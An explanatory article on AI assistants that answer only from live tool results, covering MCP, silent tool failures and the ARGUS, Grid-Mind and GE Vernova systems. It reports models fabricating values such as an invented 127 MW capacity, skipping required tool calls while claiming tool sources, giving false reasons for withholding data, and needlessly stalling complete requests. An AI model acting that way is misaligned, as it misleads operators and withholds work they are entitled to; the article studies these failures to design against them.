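# AI assistants that answer only from live tool results and refuse what their tools cannot verify

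## What does it mean for an assistant to answer only from its tools?

An assistant that answers only from its tools answers questions about the current state of a system, such as a power plant, an electricity grid or a group of servers, by querying that system and reporting the result. A large language model writes the replies, but "assistant" here means the whole product, including the model, its written instructions, its tools and the code around them. A tool is a function that the model can ask the surrounding software to run, such as a database query or a sensor reading. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the assistant is designed to state as fact only what a tool has returned and to refuse when no tool can verify the answer. Refusal here means declining because evidence is missing, not because a request is dangerous. Many research papers call this abstention.

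### Why the model cannot supply the value itself

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers set these probabilities by first training the model on huge amounts of text, and the model's internal numbers normally stay fixed once people start using it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains that statements in this first set of training text are not labelled true or false. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows regular patterns, but no pattern in the training text could tell them the processor load of a particular machine at 14:32 this afternoon.

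An assistant can get live readings, current statuses and private records only through a tool, because they change after training (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026, *Fabrication After Tool Failure*). A larger or newer model may hold more facts about servers in general, but it still won't contain an account balance or the current position of a valve.

A model can state a value even when no tool has returned one. A reader cannot tell from the wording of "CPU load is currently 42%" whether the load was measured. Stating a value as fact when the available evidence does not support it is fabrication, even if the number happens to be right. The tendency to fabricate is partly built in, because next-word training and accuracy-based tests both reward unwarranted guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

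### One question, one tool call

Suppose an operator asks for the current CPU load of srv-prod-19c, a fictional server from the benchmark that Sethi and colleagues built. Before the model can help, the assistant's software must find out which tools exist. Many assistants now do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools. In the *Tools* section of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the software requests the tool list from a separate program called the tool server. Each entry in the list has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts.

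Suppose one entry is a tool called `get_cpu_load`, with the description "current processor load of a named host" and one required argument, the host's name. The model receives the operator's question and this list, selects the tool, and writes a short structured request containing the tool's name and the argument "srv-prod-19c". The assistant's software, rather than the model, sends the request to the tool server, which queries the monitoring system and returns a payload, the data a tool sends back when called. Here the payload holds the host's name, the figure 87% and the time 14:32:05. The software adds this to the text in front of the model, and the model continues that text with the answer that srv-prod-19c was at 87% CPU load at 14:32:05.

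Sethi and colleagues write the same sequence as three equations. With *q* for the question, *s* for the assistant's instructions, *T* for the available tools and *M* for the model:

- (*τ*, *c*) = *M*<sub>call</sub>(*q*, *s*, *T*): the model selects a tool *τ* and writes a call *c*;
- *z* = *τ*(*c*): the tool returns a payload *z*;
- *y* = *M*<sub>resp</sub>(*q*, *s*, *c*, *z*): the model writes the response *y*.

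In the last line, the payload is only one of four inputs to the response, and the model also draws on everything it learned in training, so *y* need not follow from *z*. Grounding means basing each factual statement on a payload or a retrieved document instead of on the model's memory. Access to a tool does not ensure grounding, so the builders of an assistant have to impose it as an extra requirement. A useful companion to grounding is provenance, the record of which tool result, from which source and time, supports a statement. In the example, the host's name and the timestamp are the beginnings of such a record.

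### Four cases and the right response to each

The call above succeeded, but the same question can have three other outcomes, and the two design rules require a different reply for each.

| Case | What the assistant has to work with | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returns the value | Status "ok", 87%, 14:32:05 | Give the figure, the server and the time |
| The tool fails and reports an error | Status "error", request timed out | Retry if that is sensible; otherwise report the timeout and give no figure |
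| The tool returns something unusable under a success status | Status "ok", value "#Zx!!" | Report that the tool returned an unreadable value and give no figure |
| No tool covers the question | A list with a disk-space tool and nothing for CPU load | Explain that the assistant has no tool for CPU load, and make no call |

The second case is a signalled failure, in which the tool reports the problem as an error. The Model Context Protocol specification distinguishes two kinds. Execution errors, such as an invalid date or an outage in the underlying service, arrive as ordinary results with an error flag, and the specification recommends passing them to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. Protocol errors concern the request itself, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. The assistant's software may pass these to the model too but doesn't have to, and Model Context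 Protocol's *Errors*, a developer documentation page, says that the model never sees them. If the model doesn't receive an error, it can't report it, so the surrounding code has to tell the operator.

The third case, silent failure, is harder because the status indicates success but the content is useless. Sethi and colleagues call these failures "unsignalled" and list six forms: the value may be corrupted, redacted, out of date, cut off, absent, or missing because the response has the wrong structure. They define a validity function *V<sub>q</sub>*(*z*), which equals 1 if the payload *z* contains usable data for the question *q* and 0 otherwise. A reliable assistant answers when the function equals 1 and reports a failed retrieval when it equals 0. The status field does not determine which value applies, so the content must be compared with the question. Models fabricate far more often when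 they must infer a failure than when they receive an error message.

Besides inventing a plausible percentage, an assistant can go wrong by repeating "#Zx!!" as though it were the load, or by turning a missing value into "0%", which an operator would read as an idle machine. It can also withhold the figure and give a false reason, such as a nonexistent security policy. Sethi and colleagues count this as dishonest too, because it misinforms the user about why the value is unavailable.

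Automatic checks catch some of this. A tool may declare an output schema, and if it declares that the load must be a number, software can reject "#Zx!!" before the model receives it, but yesterday's 87% would pass the same check. Silent failures also occur in real tool servers. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) analysed 833 reports of faults in such servers and found stale content, as well as success responses returned when the underlying tool had failed. In one project, a lookup returned nothing and gave no error when part of the address contained an underscore, although matching content existed. The researchers chose the projects for the variety of their faults, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

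An empty result is ambiguous. "No rows returned" might mean that the server srv-prod-19c does not exist, that its monitoring agent is down, or that the query was slightly wrong. A null message, in which the tool explicitly reports that it found nothing reliable for the query, removes some of this doubt. The assistant can repeat that message, but it should not draw conclusions from an unexplained empty result.

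The fourth case depends on tool coverage, the set of questions that the assistant's tools can answer given their functions, access rights and data. Coverage can differ between two people who use the same assistant, since the Model Context Protocol specification lets a tool server list only the tools that the caller's permissions allow. Whether a refusal is honest also depends on that list. "I have no tool for CPU load" is true if the list contains only a disk-space tool, but false if it includes `get_cpu_load`. If that tool would have returned the value, the assistant has made a false refusal, which means it has declined a question that its tools could have answered.

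### Grounded, true and complete

It is tempting to treat a grounded answer as a correct one. The two properties are separate, and completeness is separate from both.

An answer can be grounded in a tool result and still be false. If a temperature sensor sticks at 60 °C while the pipe heats up to 90 °C, the tool returns 60 and the assistant reports 60. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, a relief valve that should have closed stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979, while instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed. An assistant connected to those instruments and following both design rules would have told the staff that the valve was closed.

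An answer can also be true without being grounded. If the model writes "87%" without calling a tool and the load happens to be 87%, the answer is true and complete, but no tool result supports it, and the operator cannot know that it was right only by luck.

Incomplete answers are harder to notice. Suppose an operator asks which of 200 servers are above 80% load, and the tool returns only the first 50 rows with the status "ok". The assistant finds three busy servers in those rows and names them. Each of the three statements is grounded and true, but the answer may omit a dozen other overloaded servers. If the assistant adds that these are the *only* busy servers, that claim is ungrounded, because 50 rows cannot support a claim about all 200. A report that "the monitoring tool timed out" is true and grounded in the error message, but it leaves the operator's question unanswered.

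If an assistant states only what its tools have returned, its answers have the first of these properties, grounding. Their truth depends on the instruments and the age of the data, and their completeness depends on how much the tools cover and return. The approach therefore does not guarantee true or complete answers, but grounding makes errors and omissions easier to find. For example, a person who knows which sensor produced the 60 °C reading can check that sensor.

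### Stored documents and live readings

Tools draw on two kinds of source. Retrieval searches stored documents, such as manuals or incident reports, and returns passages. A live reading queries the running system when the question arrives. A pump's manual is the right source for its maximum safe temperature, but its current temperature requires a live reading. A passage dates from when its document was written, and a live reading dates from when the measurement was taken, which may be well before the question if an intermediate program returns a saved value.

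The research that led to today's assistants began with stored documents. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a language model to a search index of 21 million short passages from Wikipedia. For each question, the system fetched the most relevant passages and used them to generate an answer. The advantage was that developers could replace the index without retraining the model. To demonstrate this, the researchers asked the system who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 index, 70% of the answers named the 2016 holder and 4% named the 2018 holder. Most of the answers were therefore grounded in the system's documents but out of date for anyone asking in 2018.

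In the same experiments, on a standard set of questions, the system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Some of those passages may have held clues, so the answers may not have come entirely from memory. Lewis and colleagues presented the figure as an advantage over systems that can only copy answers out of documents, and for general knowledge it is one. But an assistant that answers a question about a server's current load from memory is making the answer up.

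*ReAct* and *Toolformer* then let the model help decide when to look something up. Both used models far weaker than today's, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to alternate between writing a thought, taking an action such as a Wikipedia search, and reading the result. They then examined a sample of wrong answers to questions that require several passages. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without searching and none when it searched, although 23% of the failures with search came from searches that returned nothing useful. Their best method on these questions fell back on the model's memory when the search loop produced no answer within seven steps, which raised the share of correct answers from 27.4% to 35.1%. The scoring penalized a confident wrong answer no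 more than a missing one, so the fallback could only help. An assistant under the two rules has to refuse at that point instead of answering from memory.

*Toolformer* trained a model to decide when to call a tool. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. A call was kept if *L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ<sub>f</sub>*, where *L*⁺ is the prediction error with the call and its result included, *L*⁻ is the smaller of the errors with no call and with a call but no result, and *τ<sub>f</sub>* is a threshold. After training on these examples, the model generated its own calls, including which tool to use, when to use it and with what arguments. Text generation paused while the software ran the call, then resumed with the result inserted, much as in the server example.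 Of the five tools, the calendar returned the current date, which is live data, while the Wikipedia search used stored text. Another tool, a question-answering system, was itself a language model, so a "tool result" could be a second model's guess. The model learned to call a tool when doing so helped it predict text, which is much weaker than a requirement to call one before stating a fact.

Every new data source used to need its own custom connection. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered MCP as a single standard to replace these connections. The protocol has since spread widely. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month across MCP's main developer kits, though this is not a count of working assistants. MCP standardizes how tools are described, how they are called and how errors are returned.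 The message flow in the specification ends when the assistant's software passes the result to the model, and the assistant's developers decide what the model may then assert.

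## How is such an assistant built for plants, grids and servers?

To answer a question about a running system, an assistant has to choose what to look up, decide whether the result is enough, and write the reply. Developers can give each of these jobs to the model or to ordinary program code, which treats the same input the same way every time. Three systems described in 2026 divide the work differently. ARGUS, which investigates faults in groups of servers, leaves most of it to the model. Grid-Mind, which studies new connections to an electricity grid, uses code to keep certain questions from reaching the model. GE Vernova's assistant for gas power plants uses the model mainly to interpret questions and explain results.

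None of the three can operate equipment. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) surveyed assistants for networks and computing services. They found comparatively strong evidence for assistants that only read data and diagnose faults, and much less complete evidence for systems that change configurations. Even the stronger evidence can come from tests with only ten faults or forty questions.

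### ARGUS: the model investigates and code checks the evidence

Kubernetes is widely used software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. When something breaks, a monitoring system posts an alert, and the engineer on call has to search measurements, logs and configuration records in several programs. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an assistant that does this search first and posts its diagnosis under the alert in Slack, the workplace chat program. The researchers built it with an industrial partner that chose to stay anonymous. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no extra training.

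ARGUS reaches its data through separate MCP servers for the state of the Kubernetes cluster, for measurements and logs, and for NATS, the company's messaging system. The researchers also configured a server for GitLab, which stores program code, but left it off during the tests. The servers' login credentials are read-only, so nothing the model writes can change the cluster. These credentials also limit what the tools can cover.

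Before the model starts, code searches for written procedures for this kind of alert, similar past incidents, and notes on the affected subsystem. If a search finds nothing, the code keeps that section's heading in the prompt and puts "(none available)" under it. The researchers hoped this would discourage the model from inventing content to fill the gap.

The model then alternates between reasoning, calling tools and reading results, as in *ReAct*. Its instructions forbid factual claims that no retrieved output supports. The model must cite each piece of evidence by number, list the signals it could not retrieve, and write "Unknown" instead of inferring a value. These instructions put the two design rules into the prompt, but they work only if the model follows them.

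The evidence gate is code that runs when the model submits a report and checks whether the investigation has collected the minimum evidence for that type of alert. If a container (a packaged program) keeps crashing, the gate requires its logs and the state of its pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers. For a storage alert, it requires the state of the affected object and at least one measurement or log entry. If something is missing, the gate rejects the report and lists the missing categories, and the model continues its search. The gate cannot check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, so a report will pass even if the model retrieved the right logs and misread them.

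An investigation can also end without the gate's approval when the model replies in plain text without calling a tool, when it reaches its limit on steps or tool calls, when the model service returns an error, or when no tool server is available. In the last case, ARGUS relies on its procedures and past incidents, so the diagnosis contains no live data. The report gives the reason for stopping, but Slack keeps it in a collapsed block until the engineer opens it.

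Code also calculates a confidence label for each report from *R*, the fraction of tool calls that succeeded, and *N*, the number of background sources that contributed (from 0 to 3). The label is "Very High" if *R* = 1 and *N* is at least 2, "High" if *R* is at least 0.6 but below 1 and *N* is above 0, and "Very Low" if no call succeeded and *N* = 0. An earlier version had the model rate its own confidence, but the scores varied between runs of the same case. The calculated label is consistent, but it measures how well the evidence collection went, not whether the diagnosis is right. A silent failure, such as an old reading with the status "ok", would presumably count as a success and raise the label.

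To test ARGUS, Senja and colleagues deliberately caused ten faults in a test cluster and ran the assistant once on each. Of its 82 tool calls, 75 (91%) succeeded, and the other seven failed because of missing permissions or credentials. For instance, when a machine in the cluster stopped responding, the Kubernetes server refused four requests for data about it, and the model used cluster events and stored measurements to find the cause instead. ARGUS named the correct root cause in all ten cases, although the scorers judged two diagnoses only partly specific enough.

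Three of the faults produced the same alert: a program image that did not exist, a health check written to always fail, and a command with a unit suffix that the program did not accept. ARGUS identified each one correctly. It must have used the retrieved data to do so, since the alert's name was the same for all three.

Some reports made unsupported claims despite the instructions. Two raters scored the reports, and an engineer settled their disagreements and corrected some scores they had agreed on. The retrieved evidence was judged to fully support the root-cause statement in seven reports and partly support it in three. The recommended fixes were less well supported. One report advised checking the connection to Vault, a store for passwords and keys, although nothing in the evidence concerned Vault. Another proposed a command for Amazon's image registry, although the image came from a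 different registry, Docker Hub.

Six on-call engineers at the partner company reviewed a selection of the reports in interviews. All six relied on the diagnosis to form a first hypothesis but questioned the recommended fixes. They estimated the time saved at 20 to 30 minutes for unfamiliar messaging faults and two to five minutes for routine ones, though they were judging a tool developed inside their own organisation.

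One engineer described an incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that the cluster could not fetch an image. An automatic clean-up rule in the company's Amazon account had deleted the image, but ARGUS had no tool for that account, and its report did not indicate that anything was missing. The assistant can write "Unknown" only for gaps it can notice. It can list calls that failed, but a source it was never connected to produces no failed call.

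The researchers did not test the system without the "Unknown" rule, the "(none available)" marker or the gate. The results therefore show that the whole system can diagnose these ten faults, but not how much any of the safeguards reduced fabrication.

### Why an instruction to use a tool is not always followed

In ARGUS, as in most assistants by default, the model chooses at each turn whether to call a tool or answer directly. An instruction such as "always check the tool first" is only part of the prompt, so it makes a tool call more likely but doesn't prevent a direct answer.

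*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured how often models skip a required tool call. Its 750 questions all required a tool and covered finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each simulated tool returned a value different from the one a model might remember, so an answer from memory would stand out. The finance prompt, for example, included instructions to call the relevant tool for any specific value and "Do not answer from memory." Across 19 models, the share of questions without a valid call ranged from 11.8% to 28.5%. This share includes refusals and malformed calls, so it overstates how often models answered from memory.

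The same prompts required direct answers, without a tool, to questions about concepts. A model therefore had to classify each question first, and some of the skipped calls may be classification errors. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, instead called a tool on 98% of the 250 questions that needed none. It also failed to use the returned value on 30% of the questions that did need a tool.

Two small models that Soni left out of the ranking completed no tool calls, though for one of them the software that reads tool calls may have been part of the cause. In several cases their answers still began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values, so an operator who saw only the reply would have taken it for a grounded answer.

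A developer, Fathoms, reported the same problem in use in the Google developer forum post *How to enforce tool (Website Data Store) use in Conversational Agent?*. The assistant had a "MANDATORY" instruction to search a website first but still answered roughly 5–10% of questions without searching. Those answers often contained invented web and email addresses. This is one developer's estimate for one assistant on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, but it agrees with the controlled test.

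Instead of relying on the instruction, the assistant's software can force a tool call with a parameter that it sends alongside the question. OpenAI's *Function calling* lists an automatic mode, in which the model may call no tool; a "required" mode, in which it must call at least one; and a mode that forces one named function. Google Cloud's *Class Mode (2.7.0)* describes an equivalent mode, "ANY", that limits the model to tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the software writes the start of the model's reply so that the model has to call a tool and can't begin with an ordinary sentence.

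According to Anthropic, a model that is forced to call a tool skips the reasoning it would otherwise write before choosing the tool and its arguments. Several of the company's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, reject forced calls with an error. For these models, Anthropic recommends the automatic mode, in which a prompt can influence which tool the model chooses but can't force a call. Soni's 19 models included none of them, so the skip rates above may not apply to them.

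Forced calls also conflict with the rule to refuse when no tool can verify the answer. When OpenAI introduced the "required" mode in 2024, a developer asked what would happen if no tool fitted the question. Brian replied on the company's forum, in *New API feature*, that the model would have to pick the most relevant tool. Suppose an operator asks for the CPU load of srv-prod-19c and the assistant has only a disk-space tool. A forced call would make the model query the disk, and it could easily report the resulting percentage as the CPU load.

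The "required" setting does not always work. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which models that also had to write their output in a fixed structure made no tool calls at all, whether the demand for a call came from the user's message, the system instructions or the "required" setting. A developer who needs certainty has to check the log for a completed call, or have code make the call before the model writes anything.

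### Grid-Mind: code takes over the riskiest questions

Before a new solar farm or data centre connects to a power grid, engineers calculate whether the grid would stay within its voltage and loading limits. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) presents an assistant that runs these studies from a request in ordinary language. Its eleven tools mostly run simulations or read data about the simulated grid. A payload is therefore a calculated result, not a reading from a live grid, and can be no more accurate than the simulation.

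One incident during development shaped the design. Shamseldein asked how much load one bus, or connection point, could accept in a standard test grid. The model, DeepSeek-R1, had a suitable tool but answered about 127 MW without calling any tool. The simulation gave 3.9 MW, so the invented figure was about 33 times too high.

Grid-Mind now processes each message in this order:

1. Code checks whether the message asks for a maximum capacity, such as "max capacity at bus 14". If it does and an input is missing, code asks the user for it. If the inputs are complete, code runs the capacity solver and returns a summary of the result, bypassing the model.
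2. For any other connection study, code checks that the request includes the bus, the power in MW and the type of connection. If one of them is missing, code asks for it.
3. If the message passes these checks, code builds a prompt with the conversation, stored results from earlier studies, and short "lessons" drawn from past failures.
4. The model selects tools and reads their results, for at most five rounds, and then writes a reply.
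5. Code scans the reply for numerical claims such as "X MW". If it finds one and no analytical tool ran during that turn, it adds a warning that tells the user to request a simulation.
6. Code saves the study result for later questions.

The capacity solver repeatedly halves the range it searches. For a range of 0 to 500 MW, it first tests 250 MW with a full connection study. If the grid passes, the solver searches the upper half of the range, and if not, the lower half. After *n* tests the remaining range is 500/2<sup>*n*</sup> MW wide, so nine tests narrow it to less than 1 MW. The method assumes that a grid that fails at one level also fails at every higher level. If a test contradicts this, the solver scans the range in coarse steps and reports the highest level that passed.

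For capacity questions, this is stronger than a forced tool call because the model has no part in the decision. It still depends on step 1 recognising the question. That step looks for either a phrase about capacity together with a particular bus or a request for the best bus, so it can miss a question in unusual wording, which then goes to the model.

The warning in step 5 is much weaker, partly because it leaves the invented number in the reply. The check also covers the turn as a whole rather than each number, so if the model runs a power-flow simulation and then invents a capacity for another bus, the invented figure gets no warning. Shamseldein acknowledges that the scan may miss numbers in conversational phrasing and suggests tracing each number to its source instead.

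Stored results create their own provenance problem. In testing, the model called earlier runs from the same conversation "historical studies", which made them sound like independent confirmation. The prompt now explains what these records are and asks the model to prefer a new simulation for a new question, but this is another instruction that the model may not follow.

Using the model DeepSeek-V3, Grid-Mind chose the right tool, or rightly chose none, in 84.0% of 50 test scenarios. It correctly asked for the missing input in all 15 incomplete requests, but chose the right tool for only five of eight complete requests to connect a load and six of eight to connect a generator. Most of these errors came from asking for details it did not need.

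Before Shamseldein introduced the stricter check for missing inputs, the assistant handled only two of those 15 incomplete requests correctly. It often assumed a value and ran the study anyway. With the check, it handled all 15 correctly. But the same caution led it to ask unnecessary questions about complete requests, which help the user no more than a false refusal if they never end. In a small trial with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the assistant asked for confirmation on all eight complete load requests and ran none of the studies.

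The assistant passed 49 of the 56 scenarios in a second suite. A model writes "lessons" from failures on this suite, and these go into later prompts, so the result is useful for catching regressions but isn't an independent test. Both suites score how the assistant handles a request, and neither compares its numerical results with the studies that utilities use for approval.

Shamseldein tested two protections against fabrication together rather than separately, switching off both the forced routing of capacity questions and the final number check in a single experiment. The prompt's instructions against invented numbers stayed in place. DeepSeek-V3 received eight capacity questions and two others, and DeepSeek-R1 received eight capacity questions. With the two protections on or off, both models sent every capacity question to the solver, and the scan found no invented numbers. Because there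 was no fabrication even with the protections off, the experiment can't show whether they prevent it. Average time did fall with the protections on, from 36 to 25 seconds for DeepSeek-V3 and from 94 to 28 seconds for DeepSeek-R1.

The case for forced routing therefore rests mostly on logic. If code recognises a capacity question and runs the solver, the model cannot invent the answer. The 127 MW incident shows that a model can do so without forced routing, and the eight-question test shows that it doesn't every time.

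### GE Vernova's assistant: a fixed list of queries

*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a system in use at two gas power plants that are air-gapped, or cut off from outside networks. Site rules don't allow operating data to leave the plant, so the model, the database and the rest of the software run on one local server.

The assistant explains the plant's control logic, the program that runs the turbines. The program consists of tens of thousands of small function blocks connected by signals. One block may compare a temperature with a limit, and another may pass on a "true" only if both its inputs are true. Some signals trigger a trip, an automatic emergency shutdown. After a trip, an engineer has to trace the signal backwards through the blocks to find what could have caused the shutdown, which can take hours.

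The tool results come from a stored record of the control logic, not from live readings. Fu and Gabriel first tried to build this record by using an image-reading model to extract it from a 6,979-page printout. Only about half of the extracted connections were correct, and later steps did not recheck them, so any answer from that database would have been grounded in a faulty source. Controls engineers then told the team that the engineering software could export the same structure directly. The export for one controller loads in under ten seconds, and the database for a whole plant with seven controllers has about 221,000 entries. The team rebuilds it from a new export whenever the control logic changes.

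Suppose an engineer asks what signals and conditions produce L86CBPS_F_A, a trip signal for a valve on the compressor. The assistant tries to match the question to one of eight query types. Four inspect a block, inspect a signal, list what produces a signal, or list what uses one. The other four trace a signal upstream, trace it downstream, find a path between two items, or return the surrounding part of the network. Code first looks for phrases such as "what drives". If no phrase matches, the model chooses one of the eight types or "unsupported". The "unsupported" option lets the model decline when no query fits, whereas a forced tool call would make it pick the nearest one.

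Code then looks up every name in the question. If a name doesn't exist, the assistant stops and reports that it was not found. If a short name is ambiguous, the assistant lists the candidates and asks the engineer to choose. In one controller, the name RUNG_1 appears in more than 150 places, so an assistant that silently picked one could give an answer fully supported by tool results but about the wrong block.

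Next, code runs the fixed query for that type. A trace covers at most ten steps and 150 entries. The result records whether a limit cut it short, so the assistant can avoid presenting a partial result as complete, as in the earlier example of 50 rows for 200 servers. Finally, the model explains the result, but it can't change the diagram that the engineer sees beside its explanation.

For L86CBPS_F_A, the trace leads back to a block with the equation (A+D)\*~B\*C, which makes the signal true when A or D is true, B is false and C is true. Input A reports that the valve is not where the controller commanded it to be. The equation lists the conditions that could cause the trip, but it takes measurements to tell which one did. Fu and Gabriel showed this by replaying a trip from October 2025. A separate function read the archived values and found that the command had dropped from 100 to 40 while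 the valve's reported position stayed near 97.

The model still writes the explanation. In the same example, it describes another input, L14HT, as a "high-temperature condition". The equation contains only that name, so an engineer who relies on the description should check it against the signal's record.

An earlier version of the assistant let the model plan its own searches with a set of tools, much as ARGUS does. Fu and Gabriel compared the two versions on 40 questions, asking each question three times. Both versions used the same model, the same database and the same instruction to answer only from retrieved evidence.

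| Measure | Model plans the search | Fixed queries |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness, scored by a language model | 85% | 94% |
| Median response time | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Response time that 95% of answers stayed within | 108.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
| Average text processed per question, in tokens (word pieces) | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Average database requests per question | 9.1 | 2.0 |
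| Overlap of retrieved entries between repeated runs | 0.61 | 1.0 |

The fixed version used a twentieth of the tokens and about a third of the time. The overlap in the last row is the number of entries two runs share, divided by the number that appear in either run. Fixed queries always retrieved the same evidence for the same question. When the model planned the search, the evidence changed from run to run, so two engineers asking the same question could have received answers based on different parts of the control logic.

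The earlier version made between 0 and 31 database requests per question. When it made none, the model answered without looking anything up, despite the instruction to use only retrieved evidence. The fixed version can't skip the search on a supported question, because the model doesn't decide whether to search. Because the experiment changed only how the search was planned, it is the clearest evidence from these three systems for moving the decision to search into code.

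The comparison favours the fixed version in one respect, because the 40 questions came from templates that match its eight query types. All the questions concerned the surroundings of one alarm. Software generated the reference answers, and no human expert checked the scores.

All 40 test questions fit the eight supported types and concerned items that existed, so none tested a refusal. The experiment therefore can't show how often the assistant recognises an unsupported question, or how often it rejects one it could have answered. Stopping when a name is missing takes only simple code and should work reliably. The "unsupported" outcome is less certain, because it often depends on the model's classification, and questions outside the eight types are hard to recognise. If the model picks the wrong type, the code will retrieve accurate evidence that doesn't answer the user's question.

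### What the code guarantees in each design

| | ARGUS | Grid-Mind | GE Vernova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tool call | The model | Code for recognised capacity questions, the model for the rest | Code runs a fixed query; rules or the model choose its type |
| What code guarantees | Read-only access; minimum evidence before the gate accepts a report | A solver result for recognised capacity questions; a request for missing inputs | A database search for every supported question, with the same evidence each time for the same query |
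| What happens without evidence | The model should write "Unknown"; the gate can send a report back | Code asks for inputs, or adds a warning to a number | Code stops at an unknown name; an "unsupported" classification ends the request |
| What the model still writes | The diagnosis, its explanation and the fixes | Most replies, including their numbers | The explanation |
| Tests of missing evidence | Two faults with some data out of reach | 15 requests with missing inputs | None |

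The three designs can't be ranked by their scores because the tasks, models and scoring methods differ. Their guarantees can be compared. As code takes over more of the choices from the model, the guarantees become stronger but cover fewer questions. GE Vernova's assistant has eight query types and doesn't answer questions outside them, even when an engineer could easily find the answer in the database. ARGUS can try another approach when one fails, as it did when the Kubernetes server refused its requests about the failed machine. A fixed query could do the same only if a developer had foreseen that refusal. Fu and Gabriel make the same distinction, recommending fixed queries when developers can list the valid operations in advance and planning by the model when they can't.

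All three designs, even the strictest, control what the assistant retrieves more tightly than what it writes. GE Vernova's model could still misstate the correct evidence it receives, and the engineer's protection is being able to check the text against the diagram beside it. Grid-Mind removes this risk for capacity questions, where code reports the figure, but not for its other replies. ARGUS requires citations, yet the retrieved evidence did not fully support three of its ten root-cause statements.

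## Do answers in technical fields become more accurate with live data?

The clearest direct test suggests that the right data make answers much more accurate. On 40 questions about how power grids are connected, one model's correct answers rose from 28 to 39 when it was given the verified layout of the grid. But few studies make this comparison, and this one used reference data rather than live readings. The tests of ARGUS, Grid-Mind and the GE Vernova assistant did not include a run without the tools, so they can't show how much the tools improved the answers.

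### What a fair comparison needs

To test whether live data improves accuracy, researchers must ask the same model the same questions with and without the data, and they must know the correct answers. If the model also changes, they can't tell which change affected the score. They must also count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, because an invented figure can mislead an operator in a way that a refusal can't.

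For a purely live value, such as a server's CPU load, accuracy alone is almost uninformative, because the model with the tool is bound to be more accurate. It is more useful to measure how often the model without the tool refuses and how often it invents a number. Accuracy is more informative for questions that a model might answer from memory or by reasoning, such as how a standard test grid is wired or why a service has failed.

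Refusals can also make a system look better than it is. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that withholds an answer after repeated tool errors, or when the answer contains a number not found in any tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the monitor withheld the answer on 33.5% of tasks, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have cut that share to about 37% (55.8% × 0.665), so the monitor's selection of which answers to withhold accounts for only about four points of the 23-point drop.

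Test questions should include some about systems with nothing wrong. According to *FaulT-Bench* (2026), researchers had tested earlier network-troubleshooting assistants only on incidents with a real fault and an accurate report, so nobody had measured how often the assistants reported a fault in a healthy network. False alarms are a major cost in network operations.

Removing a tool takes away two functions at once. A database tool, for example, runs queries and shows the model how the database is organised. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) explains that a lower score without the tool proves that the assistant depended on it, but not which function it needed. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the model the data directly, without a tool call.

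### Power systems: one model with and without the data

*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) is a benchmark of 200 questions on power systems, 40 in each of five categories. Ten models answered every question once, which gave 2,000 responses. Two of the researchers graded each response without knowing which model had written it, and they agreed on 97.85% before discussing the rest.

| Category | What the model has to do | Correct, ten models | Correct, GPT-5.4 |
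|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Calculate a quantity or find the best option | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| Topology | State which parts of a grid are connected | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Constraints | Find voltages or loads outside their limits | 21.75% | 62.5% |
| False premise | Reject a wrong assumption and accept a valid one | 55.25% | 87.5% |
| Abstention | Answer if the evidence is sufficient, refuse if not | 58.75% | 87.5% |
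| All | | 39.35% | 73.5% |

In this main test, the models had only the question, without tools, code execution, document search or a numerical solver. The 39.35% average therefore doesn't measure how assistants with tools perform. It also combines scores from 18.5% to 73.5% across a very mixed group that included several small models.

The abstention score needs breaking down. One of its questions gives the voltage magnitudes at the two ends of a line with no losses, 1.00 and 1.01, and asks which way the power flows. The flow on such a line is

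*P* = (*V*₁*V*₂ / *X*) sin(*δ*₁ − *δ*₂),

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the magnitudes, *X* is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current) and *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ are the phase angles of the voltages. The direction depends on the angles, which the question doesn't give, so the right response is to refuse.

The models handled 77.89% of the 19 answerable questions correctly but only 41.43% of the 21 unanswerable ones. They gave unsupported answers to the rest of the unanswerable questions. This weakness is hard to see in the combined score of 58.75%, because a model that never refused could still score 47.5% by getting every answerable question right. The models had no instruction to refuse when information was missing, so an assistant whose prompt includes one might do better.

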